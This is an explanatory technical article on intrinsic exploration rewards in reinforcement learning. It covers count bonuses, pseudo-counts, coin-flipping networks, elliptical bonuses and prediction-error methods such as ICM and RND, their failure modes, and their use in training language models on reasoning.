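# Intrinsic rewards from models trained on an agent's own experience

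## How a reward comes to depend on where the agent has been

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent works inside an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of web pages. At each step it observes a state (the position of the pieces, say), picks an action, and receives the next state along with a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward over time. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual target, the discounted return, which is the next reward, plus $\gamma$ times the one after it, plus $\gamma^2$ times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a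 reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

The task usually supplies the reward, such as a point for clearing a level or a 1 when a robot's gripper closes on a cup. This task reward, also called extrinsic reward, is often rare. An agent that must cross several rooms in the right order before its first point receives only zeros for a very long time, which give it nothing to learn from. A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own software computes without any score from the task. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest version, in which the agent receives $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for visiting state $s$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that state. An intrinsic reward that is larger for states the agent has rarely encountered is called a novelty bonus.

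A table of counts stops being useful when states are camera images, because hardly any image appears twice. Familiarity then has to be estimated by an auxiliary model, such as a network that predicts the next observation or a model of how probable each state is. The auxiliary model learns from the data the agent collects.

### One turn of the loop

The agent trains on the sum of the two rewards:

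$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t + \beta \, b(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; \phi_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $b$ is the intrinsic reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$, and $\beta$ is a weight the designer picks. $\phi_t$ denotes the auxiliary model's parameters at time $t$, which are counts if the model is a counter or weights if it is a network. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) includes $\phi_t$ in the formula because the reward changes whenever these parameters do. Training then repeats these steps.

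1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, actions and task rewards, often in a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
2. The software updates the auxiliary model on the new data, which moves $\phi_t$.
3. It computes the intrinsic reward from the updated model. (Some methods score each step first and update afterwards.)
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward actions with a higher total reward.
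5. The new policy visits states in different proportions, so the next batch of data differs from the last, and the auxiliary model moves again.

With a fixed reward, steps 2 and 3 do not occur. A chess program gets the same reward of 1 for a checkmate on the last day of training as on the first, and only its policy changes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that the standard proofs that training settles on a good policy assume a fixed reward. A novelty bonus breaks this assumption. The same room gives a reward of 1.00 on the first visit and 0.10 on the hundredth, and an agent that observes the room but not the visit count cannot tell which it will get. This makes the reward non-stationary. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) note that estimates of long-run value then need more data because the reward they are tracking keeps changing.

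The size of the bonus can change even when $\beta$ is constant. *Venture* (2026), a method for robot policies that act on images and language, sets $\beta$ once at the start so that the average episode's novelty return is one tenth of the reward for a success. Its tests replayed recorded calls to the policy in rounds of 128. The novelty return was on target in the first round by construction, but averaged only 0.04 to 0.05 of a success's reward over the next four rounds. The novelty score depends on running statistics of recent experience and is very sensitive to their starting values. When they started at zero mean and unit variance instead, the projected novelty return from the fifth round on averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success per episode, large enough that a policy could earn more reward by neglecting its task.

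### Two rooms

An agent in a two-room environment has spent 99 steps in room A and one in room B. A count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.10 in A and 1.00 in B. A probability model fitted to the same 100 visits, by adding one to each count and dividing by the new total, gives A a probability of 100/102 and B 2/102. If the reward is the natural logarithm of that probability, it is −0.02 in A and −3.93 in B. The count bonus therefore favors going to B, while the log-probability reward favors staying in A.

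| Reward | Room A, 99 visits | Room B, 1 visit | Room B after one more visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| log of add-one frequency | −0.02 | −3.93 | −3.54 |

The last column shows whether one more visit to a state lowers or raises that state's reward, a test that applies to any reward of this family. Under the count bonus, another visit lowers the reward. An agent that always picks the room with the higher reward spends its next 98 steps in B, until the reward in both rooms is 0.10, and then divides its time evenly between them. This self-correcting loop evens out the visitation distribution (how often the policy visits each state), and in a larger world it tends to raise coverage (the share of reachable states the agent has visited).

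Under the logarithm, visiting a room raises its reward, which encourages the agent to visit it again. Spending 98 low-reward steps in B to even out the counts would not help either. Each room would then give a reward of $\ln(1/2)$, or −0.69, which is much worse than the −0.02 the agent got by staying in A.

The same auxiliary model can be used to reward visits to either familiar or unfamiliar places. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, turn the same add-one predictor into a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which would give a reward of 0.10 in A and 0.71 in B. Flipping the sign of the logarithm also favors B, with rewards of 0.02 in A and 3.93 in B. A sign error in the code therefore produces an agent that stays in one room while its intrinsic reward rises during training.

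*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes intrinsic rewards as reactive, because the software can reward a new observation only after the agent has made it. If room C is behind a door the agent has never opened, even a self-correcting bonus for C has not yet affected the policy. The agent has to get there by a chance action, or because what it learned about A and B happens to carry over.

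### Seeking the familiar on purpose

Some designers want a self-reinforcing reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) observe in *SMiRL* that many environments produce novelty without the agent seeking it, as when blocks keep falling, enemies keep firing, or something keeps knocking the robot over. Their agent learns to minimise surprise. Its reward for each state it reaches is the log-probability of that state under a simple density model of the states it has seen so far in the episode. After every step, the algorithm adds the new state to the history, refits the model, and gives the policy the model's parameters along with the next state. It wipes the history at the end of the episode.

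In Tetris, crowded boards are unusual, and the agent can avoid them only by clearing rows. After 3,000 epochs of training, it played without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Novelty-seeking agents produced increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

An agent learns very little from the same reward in a static environment. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested the log-probability reward with both signs, so that one agent minimised surprise and another maximised it. In a static maze, the minimiser stood in place while the maximiser learned to reach the goal. The results reversed on a map full of randomly moving butterflies, where the minimiser caught butterflies, since each catch removed a source of change, and the maximiser avoided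 them.

The direction of the loop predicts where the agent will go, but whether that is useful depends on how much the world changes by itself. Berseth and colleagues propose measuring this by comparing the entropy of the visited states (roughly, how spread out the visits are) for a surprise minimiser, a novelty seeker and a random policy. In Tetris, the minimiser was 11.9 below the random policy and the novelty seeker only 1.5 above it, so there is far more room to impose order than to add variety. In the Atari game Berzerk, the minimiser was 2.9 below and the novelty seeker 17.2 above. Hugessen and colleagues automate the choice between the two objectives. Their agent picks the sign of its reward for each episode and comes to favour whichever sign moves the entropy furthest from a random agent's, in either direction.

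### How the loop fails

Entrenchment is staying in familiar states because the auxiliary model scores them above unfamiliar ones. Room A under the logarithmic reward is the smallest example, and the motionless agent in the maze is an example with a trained agent. Hugessen and colleagues use an older name, the dark room problem, for an agent that finds a spot where nothing happens and stops exploring. This can happen even when moving on would earn the agent more of its own reward. Berseth and colleagues built a haunted house in which enemies chase the agent until it finds the doors to a safe room. The safe room has the lowest long-run surprise on the map, but an agent trained only to minimise surprise did not explore enough to reach it. The agent reached it once the experimenters added a count bonus.

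The two rewards could work together because the count bonus measures novelty against all the agent's past experience, while the surprise reward measures it against only the current episode.

Oscillation is movement back and forth among a few states while coverage stops growing. One cause is an auxiliary model that does not retain old visits, so a state counts as new again after the agent has been away for a while. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which trains agents to explore web applications, guards against this with a permanent record. An action earns a reward only if it produces something not yet in the record, and returning to the start page does not clear the record. Morere and Ramos describe a slower version of the problem. The agent's estimate of long-run value still reflects the earlier bonus for a new area after that bonus has shrunk, so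 the agent may get stuck moving between neighbouring states.

The policy and the auxiliary model can also cycle instead of settling. Suppose the density model in the two-room example is trained only on the latest batch of data. The policy moves entirely to B, the model then rates A as rare, the policy moves entirely to A, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) treats this as a two-player game and trains each side against the average of the other's past versions, a procedure known to converge. The policy to use for exploration is also the historical average, because the last one trained can heavily favor some states.

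An agent can forget how to reach places it once reached, and the self-correcting loop is part of the cause. Suppose the agent starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, using up the bonus there, and then turns to the right one, where the nearby states still give a bonus. After months of simulated play, the unexplored half of the left corridor is as novel as before, but the states leading to it give almost no bonus and the policy no longer encodes the route. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment and proposes it as a hypothesis for why many earlier exploration methods fell short. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes it to a distant intrinsic reward combined with catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old knowledge when it trains on new data.

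### Noise, and where the idea came from

The last failure is attraction to noise. In the standard example, an agent that earns reward for surprising observations can watch random static on a television forever, because every new frame is a surprise. More visits reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, but they cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness such as the static.

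A coin shows how a reward mixes them up. Suppose a coin is fair and the auxiliary model believes it lands heads 90% of the time. If the reward is the surprise of each flip, $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the outcome, the average is 1.74 bits. Murphy gives the general decomposition, for a true distribution $p$ and a learned one $q$:

$$\text{expected surprise} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

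The second term is the model's error, here 0.74 bits, which goes to zero as the model learns. The first is the entropy of the coin, which stays at 1 bit per flip. In terms of the earlier test, another visit doesn't change the reward once the model has learned the odds, so the reward gives the agent no reason to leave. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that a bonus that never fades can make the final policy worse at the actual task than the best possible one. They prove that bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about how the environment works, converge to zero.

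Rewarding an agent for rarely seen observations does not fully protect it from being drawn to uninformative randomness. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps showing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from it. The count bonus is nevertheless higher in play mode, because observations are spread over more labels. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Rewards for surprise lead to the same choice. These results apply to ideal maximisers, so an agent in training might still inspect the alarm by accident.

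The problem is about as old as the method. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* recounts that Sutton's 1990 Dyna-Q+ agent already had a bonus that grew with the time since its last visit to a state, which kept it checking whether the world had changed. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes an earlier scheme of his own that rewarded a controller whenever its world model predicted wrongly. As the model improved, the reward disappeared, and the controller became "bored" and went elsewhere. He also saw that the controller would keep seeking out whatever was inherently unpredictable, so he proposed rewarding improvement instead. A second module learns how reliable the model's predictions are, and the agent earns the change in that reliability on top of any external reward.

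He tested the idea in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Random search is a weak baseline, however, and the experiment did not compare the method with the older error-based reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) applies the same principle by rewarding the agent for the drop in expected prediction error from one model update to the next, and reports better results than existing intrinsic rewards in both noisy and noise-free environments.

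## Estimating how often a state has been visited

When a world has few states, the auxiliary model can be a table of counts. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an agent with such a table acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. For each state $s$ and action $a$, their agent stores the number of tries $n(s,a)$, the average reward $\hat R(s,a)$, and the fraction of tries $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ that led to each next state $s'$. From these it computes a value for every action, which estimates the discounted return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards:

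$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The last term is the count bonus, here computed for each state-action pair. The rest is the standard equation for planning in a known world. The value of an untried action starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest return possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

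The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the average of $n$ random rewards typically misses the true mean by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. The bonus can therefore cover the likely error. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but its first four tries give 0, 0, 1 and 0. A second action always gives 0.3. An agent without a bonus compares 0.25 with 0.3 and never tries the first action again, so its estimate stays at 0.25, below the true mean of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and no later rewards to consider, the first action scores 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. The second action's score drops below that after five tries (0.30 + 0.447), so the agent returns to the first action and collects the data that correct the estimate.

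### What the guarantee covers

Strehl and Littman set the weight to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)}{2}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating an entry, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. With this weight, there is at least a $1-\delta/2$ chance that no value ever falls below the true optimal one.

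This optimism limits how often the agent can go wrong. If its values are accurate along the path it is about to take, it is acting nearly optimally. Otherwise, it has a fair chance of soon reaching an action with fewer than $m$ tries, which can happen at most $m|S||A|$ times. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from the current state on all but roughly $|S|^2|A| / (\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

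The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor below 1, and an agent that observes the full state and re-solves its model after every update. It bounds the number of bad steps but not when they happen, because the agent may reach a new region late and make mistakes there.

The numbers are also far from practical. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the expression comes to 320 billion steps, while the best lower bound that Strehl and Littman cite comes to about 8,000. If $m$ is 1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.05, $\beta$ is 28.8, and an action needs about 830 tries before its bonus falls to 1, the largest reward the task can give in a step. In nearly all later work, researchers choose a smaller $\beta$ by trial and error, which keeps the form of the bonus but means the proof no longer applies. A policy network that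 never re-solves a model also has the problem of the changing reward described earlier, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues address by adding the counts to the network's input.

### From a probability to a count

For images, where a table of counts is no help, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, recover a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to every state. The software reads off the probability $\rho$ of a state, trains the model on that state once, and reads off the new probability $\rho'$. It then asks what count would produce the same change in a plain frequency table. If the state had appeared $\hat N$ times out of $\hat n$, then

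$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Substituting $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$ into the second equation gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A large jump in probability means the model had little training on the state, so the pseudo-count is low and the bonus $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is high.

Viteri and colleagues work this out for an add-one predictor over four labels. After $t$ observations, $N$ of them of the label in question, the two probabilities are

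$$\rho = \frac{N+1}{t+4}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+2}{t+5}$$

Here $1-\rho'$ equals $(t+3-N)/(t+5)$, and $\rho'-\rho$ equals $(t+3-N)/((t+4)(t+5))$. Everything but $N+1$ cancels in the formula for $\hat N$, so $\hat N = N+1$. If a label has appeared three times in ten observations, one more appearance raises its probability from 4/14 to 5/15, and its pseudo-count is 4. The extra 1 is the count every label had at the start, and it keeps the bonus finite for a label the agent has never seen.

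The formula works only if training the model on a state raises that state's probability. Bellemare and colleagues call such a model learning-positive. If the probability does not change, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero, however new the state. If the probability falls from 0.020 to 0.019, which can happen when a neural network's update overshoots, the pseudo-count is −19.6 and the bonus would be the square root of a negative number.

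The size of the change matters too. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the model's learning rate to decay over time. If each update instead moves the probabilities a fixed 1% of the way toward the latest state, the formula gives $\hat N = 99\rho$. A state that fills a tenth of the agent's time then never gets a pseudo-count above about 10, and its bonus stays near 0.32 even after a million visits instead of continuing to fall.

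### When the density model generalises

A density model has to generalise to be useful, but generalising can also make its counts misleading. For example, a crude model of two-pixel images might track each pixel separately. If the agent has seen both pixels dark 50 times and both bright 50 times, the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to an image with one dark and one bright pixel, which has never appeared. The formula gives this image a pseudo-count of 37, the same as each of the two images the agent has seen 50 times. The agent would therefore get almost no bonus for finding a new combination of familiar parts.

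Bellemare and colleagues used a better model, which predicts each pixel of a shrunken greyscale image from other pixels, and tested it on the Atari game Freeway. A scripted player waited at the roadside for 250,000 frames, walked up across the road for another 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the player was waiting, because the scenes at the roadside and the far side have much in common. The true totals were 1,285 arrivals and about 140,000 visits to the starting position. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these totals and the ratio between them was wrong, but the starting position correctly had the higher count.

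Roughly ordering states by how often they had been visited was enough in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to cross trap-filled rooms before scoring. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, or at most 0.5. Within 50 million frames, the agent consistently passed through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, most of which earlier agents had never reached. The benefit depends on the game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) found that pseudo-counts lowered scores on most of the easier games tested.

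### Counting hash codes

Hashing still uses a table of counts, but it counts short codes instead of states. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes software that maps each state to a code, counts how often each code has occurred, and computes the bonus from that count. If the mapping is fixed, the software learns only the counts, which it updates from every state the agent visits. Each visit raises the count for that state's code by exactly one.

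Hashing generalises between states only by giving them the same code, which makes them share a count. If the code comes from a heavily shrunken image, a room where a small key has just appeared may share a count with the same room without the key. If the code is too detailed, a flickering torch or a running clock gives the same room a new code at every step, and the agent can collect a fresh bonus by standing still. The designer has to know which differences matter. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to hashing and to similar shortcuts, such as Go-Explore's practice of heavily shrinking images before sorting them into bins.

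### Averaging coin flips

Lobel and colleagues train a network to output the bonus directly, without estimating probabilities. Their method relies on the fact that if a fair coin is flipped $n$ times, with heads scored as +1 and tails as −1, the average score has an expected value of zero and its square has an expected value of $1/n$. The squared average can therefore be used to estimate the number of flips.

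The coin-flipping network turns this into an ordinary regression problem:

1. On each visit to a state, the software flips $d$ coins and stores the state with the resulting list of +1s and −1s in a replay buffer.
2. It trains the network $f$ to predict the list from the state, using squared error.
3. Since the lists are random, the best the network can do for a repeated state is to output the average of that state's lists.
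4. The bonus is the root mean square of the outputs:

$$b(s) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert f(s)\rVert^2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Suppose an agent visits a state three times, flipping four coins each time, and the three lists of flips average to 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The mean of the squares of these four numbers is 1/3, the inverse of the true count. Other flips could give a different estimate. The variance formula in the paper implies that with 20 coins and a perfectly fitted network, the estimated inverse count of a frequently visited state has a typical error of about 32%. Using more coins reduces this error.

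Unlike a density model, the network can train on batches and revisit the same data many times, since each visit leaves its own entry in the buffer. But this means the count is stored in the buffer, so the agent may start to oscillate if the buffer discards old entries. In Montezuma's Revenge, a larger buffer slightly improved results.

For a state unlike any in the training data, the network's output tends to be close to zero, as it is for a state with a very high visit count, so the most novel states would earn the smallest bonus. To correct this, Lobel and colleagues add the output of a second network with fixed random weights, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Where the trained network outputs zero, the bonus is then about 1, the value for a single visit. For states the agent visits, the trained network gradually learns to cancel the random output. The correction does not help with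 a new state that resembles familiar ones, because the trained network already cancels the random output for such states.

Rare states can also get the wrong bonus because the network has hardly trained on them. In a uniform sample, a state with 100 visits appears 100 times as often as a state with one. The method therefore draws rare and recently added states more often.

In a grid world with only images as input, the coin-flipping bonus was close to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after 100,000 steps, where $N$ is the true visit count. A bonus based on pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a neural density model, was the same for states visited once and states visited 25 times. On nine tasks with a simulated robot arm, the coin-flipping agent did better than an agent using random network distillation, a popular bonus based on prediction error, on six and tied on one. The two agents did about equally well on the standard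 version of Montezuma's Revenge, but the coin-flipping agent did better on a more random version.

### The elliptical bonus

The elliptical bonus measures how far a state lies from the directions the agent has already covered. An auxiliary model $\psi$ turns each observation into a short vector, called an embedding. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the formula as

$$b(s) = \psi(s)^\top C^{-1} \psi(s), \qquad C = \sum_{i} \psi(s_i)\,\psi(s_i)^\top$$

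where the sum runs over the states visited so far in the current trajectory. Each visit adds to $C$ in the direction of that state's embedding, which shrinks the bonus for anything pointing the same way. $C$ has no inverse until the visits have covered every direction, so implementations usually start it at a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$.

If each state's vector has a 1 in a position unique to that state and 0s elsewhere (a one-hot embedding), $C$ is a diagonal matrix of counts. Ignoring $\lambda$, the bonus is then $1/N$, which falls faster than the table method's $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 100 visits, it is 0.01 rather than 0.10. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm with a bonus of at most a constant times $1/N$ can offer the kind of guarantee Strehl and Littman proved. Taking the square root of the bonus gives $1/\sqrt{N}$ again.

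With learned embeddings, a visit to one state can also lower the bonus for others. Suppose the agent has visited a state with embedding (1, 0) four times and one with (0, 1) once. Their bonuses are 0.25 and 1. A state at (0.5, 0.5) that the agent has never seen gets 0.31, less than a third of the bonus for the state it has seen once. The bonus ignores any difference between states that $\psi$ leaves out, so a new state with embedding (1, 0) also gets 0.25. While $\psi$ is still training, the bonus can also be too high, because an update may move a familiar state's embedding to a direction that $C$ has not covered, making the state look new. $C$ covers a single trajectory, so every state counts as new again when the next trajectory starts.

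The elliptical bonus and the coin-flipping network are closely related. If the network is linear in fixed embeddings and fits the coin flips by least squares, its expected squared output per coin is exactly $\psi(s)^\top C^{-1}\psi(s)$, where $C$ is summed over the replay buffer. In that case the two methods differ only in whether they take a square root and in how much history they cover.

### Counting a language model's lines of reasoning

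A language model that trains on maths problems typically gets a reward only for the final answer. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the token the model picks then fully determines the next state. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so counting them requires a method that generalises. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) used a coin-flipping network to count prompts and responses during training on preferences.

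*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same network to reasoning in a method called MERCI. A second copy of the language model processes each response, and a small network on top of it produces 20 coin-flip outputs per token. Before the main training, this estimator is trained on responses from the original model so that its first bonuses are not arbitrary.

The argument for the bonus starts from the known transitions. Since the model knows what state each token leads to, the only thing left to be uncertain about is the reward, and the variance of that estimate falls as $1/N$. Variances of independent errors add up along a response, while standard deviations do not. Over 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the total standard deviation is 10, but adding a bonus of 1 per step would give 100 and favour long responses. MERCI therefore adds the estimated variances first and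 takes the square root at the end:

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s_i)\rVert^2}$$

Here $l$ is the length of the response and $I$ is the set of tokens that pass three filters. The first keeps the tokens with the highest estimates, the top 30% in the maths experiments. The second drops isolated spikes and keeps runs of neighbouring tokens. The third removes content unrelated to solving the problem, such as pointless repetition, rare characters and computer code.

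The third filter addresses a weakness of any count, which is that it rewards variety even when the variety is uninformative. When first tested, the estimator gave high scores to unusual lines of reasoning, but also to Python code and its supposed output, because such text was rare. The model had no way to run code. A count bonus should fade as code becomes common, but there are endless ways to write irrelevant code, and each variant can earn its own bonus, as with the alarm machine's display.

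MERCI then adds the bonus to GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to each problem (eight here) and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. MERCI standardises $B$ within the same group and sets negative values to zero, so only responses with above-average novelty receive a bonus. If $B$ became ten times smaller for every response, the standardised values would stay the same, so the bonus does not fade with repeated visits as one computed from a table of visit counts would. Zhang and colleagues instead reduce its weight on a schedule.

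A cap keeps the bonus from changing a score by more than half, so a wrong answer with a score of −1 can rise to at most −0.5 and stays negative. The cap also limits exploration. If all eight responses are wrong, their scores are all zero, so the cap reduces the bonus to zero. MERCI can therefore shift the model toward unusual solutions on problems it sometimes solves, but not on problems where every sampled response fails.

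The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, and six benchmarks. The table gives two averages: the percentage of problems that at least one of many attempts solved, and the percentage of all attempts that were correct. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training | Problems solved at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2 | 40.5 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 67.4 | 42.2 |
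| … without the filter for irrelevant content | 63.8 | 38.9 |
| … without the other two filters | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| … adding standard deviations instead of variances | 66.2 | 41.9 |
| DAPO | 66.9 | 42.2 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 69.0 | 44.9 |

The 65.2 for GRPO is the average of the six benchmark scores in the paper, although the paper gives the average as 65.8. Without the filter for irrelevant content, the bonus made the model worse than plain GRPO on both measures, so whether exploration helped depended on what counted as novel.

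The share of correct attempts rose on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.3 points under GRPO. The evidence that the model solves a wider range of problems is weaker. Under GRPO, the share of problems solved at least once rose on three benchmarks and fell slightly on the other three. The whole average gain comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where the model solved four more of the 60 problems. The results don't include the spread across repeated training runs, so chance could explain this difference. However, training plain GRPO for more than twice as long did not close the gap, and it lowered the share of problems solved at least once to 61.6%.

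Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a benchmark it had not trained on. With one attempt per question, adding MERCI to GRPO raised the score from 74.7 to 78.0. With 16 attempts, the original model solved 94.6% of the questions, GRPO 82.9% and GRPO with MERCI 85.6%. Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of questions the model could solve, and MERCI's count bonus reversed less than a quarter of that drop.

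## Rewarding prediction error

A network trained on many images of one room usually makes small errors there and larger errors in a room that is new to it. Its error can therefore stand in for a visit count, without a density model or a table of hash codes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of error: too little data, randomness in whatever the network predicts, a network that is too small or lacks information it needs, and training that fails to find the best solution the network could represent. All four raise the reward, but only a lack of data is a good reason to go back to a state.

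### Choosing what to predict

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, predicts the next state. Predicting its raw pixels would reward an agent for watching leaves move in a breeze, so ICM predicts a vector of learned features instead:

1. An encoder $\phi$ turns the current and next images into feature vectors.
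2. An inverse model guesses from the two vectors which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the next vector from the current one and the action.
4. The forward model's squared error is the reward, and the forward model trains to reduce it.

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the forward model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale. The movement of leaves doesn't help the inverse model predict the action, so the encoder isn't trained to represent it. Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze from the game Doom by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels solved the maze without the noise but struggled with it.

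This protection does not cover noise that the agent causes. If a button on a remote control switches a television to a random picture, the new picture shows that the agent pressed the button. The encoder may therefore record the picture, which the forward model can never predict.

Random network distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, drops the next state as a target and predicts the output of a network with random weights:

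1. The software creates a target network $f$ with random weights and never trains it.
2. It rescales each observation by the running mean and standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A randomly acting agent supplies the first statistics.
3. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains to match the target's output on the states the agent visits.
4. The reward is the predictor's squared error, divided by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return.

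$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{(before the division)}$$

The target always gives the same output for the same image, and the designer can choose a target that the predictor can represent, so the remaining causes of error are lack of data and imperfect training. To check that the error depends on familiarity, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a few images of another digit. Its error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

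In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms without any task reward. The best agent that combined both rewards, with a separate value estimate for each, often found 22. Most of the runs used 1.97 billion frames, nearly 40 times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed to reach 15 rooms. (Other methods subtract RND's error from the reward, to keep a policy near familiar data.)

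Ensemble disagreement uses several forward models with different starting weights, all trained on the agent's data. The reward is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the $d$ features:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(s_t,a_t)_j\big]$$

where $i$ runs over the models. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which tests curiosity rewards on a virtual zebrafish, uses three models. With plenty of data the models converge on the same prediction, while with little data their different starting points still show. The formula does not contain the next state, so the software can score an action before the agent takes it. The same measure also works for other auxiliary models, such as classifiers that tell an agent's skills apart.

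### Targets that train on the agent's data

RND's target is fixed, but ICM's encoder keeps training on the data the agent collects. A state's features can therefore change, and its reward with them, even if the agent has not revisited it. The same can happen with the elliptical bonus.

The features can also collapse. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the forward model predicts perfectly and the reward is zero everywhere. ICM's inverse model counteracts this, because identical vectors contain no information about the action. Growing features cause the opposite problem. If every feature vector doubles in length and the predictions scale to match, the squared error quadruples, even though nothing in the environment has become less familiar.

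*Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) deliberately retrains RND's target, in three versions. One version trains the target to distinguish consecutive frames from frames further apart. Its features grew exponentially as the agent reached new states, and eventually exploded. Adding a penalty on the size of the similarity scores to the training loss stopped this. Another version includes a term that pushes each feature to vary enough within a batch, which guards against collapse.

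Stored features also go out of date when the encoder changes. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) train an image encoder, a forward model and a policy together on simulated robot arms. They keep the original images in the replay buffer and encode them again after each encoder update, before training the forward model. The forward model's loss does not update the encoder, which could otherwise reduce that loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict, including details that matter.

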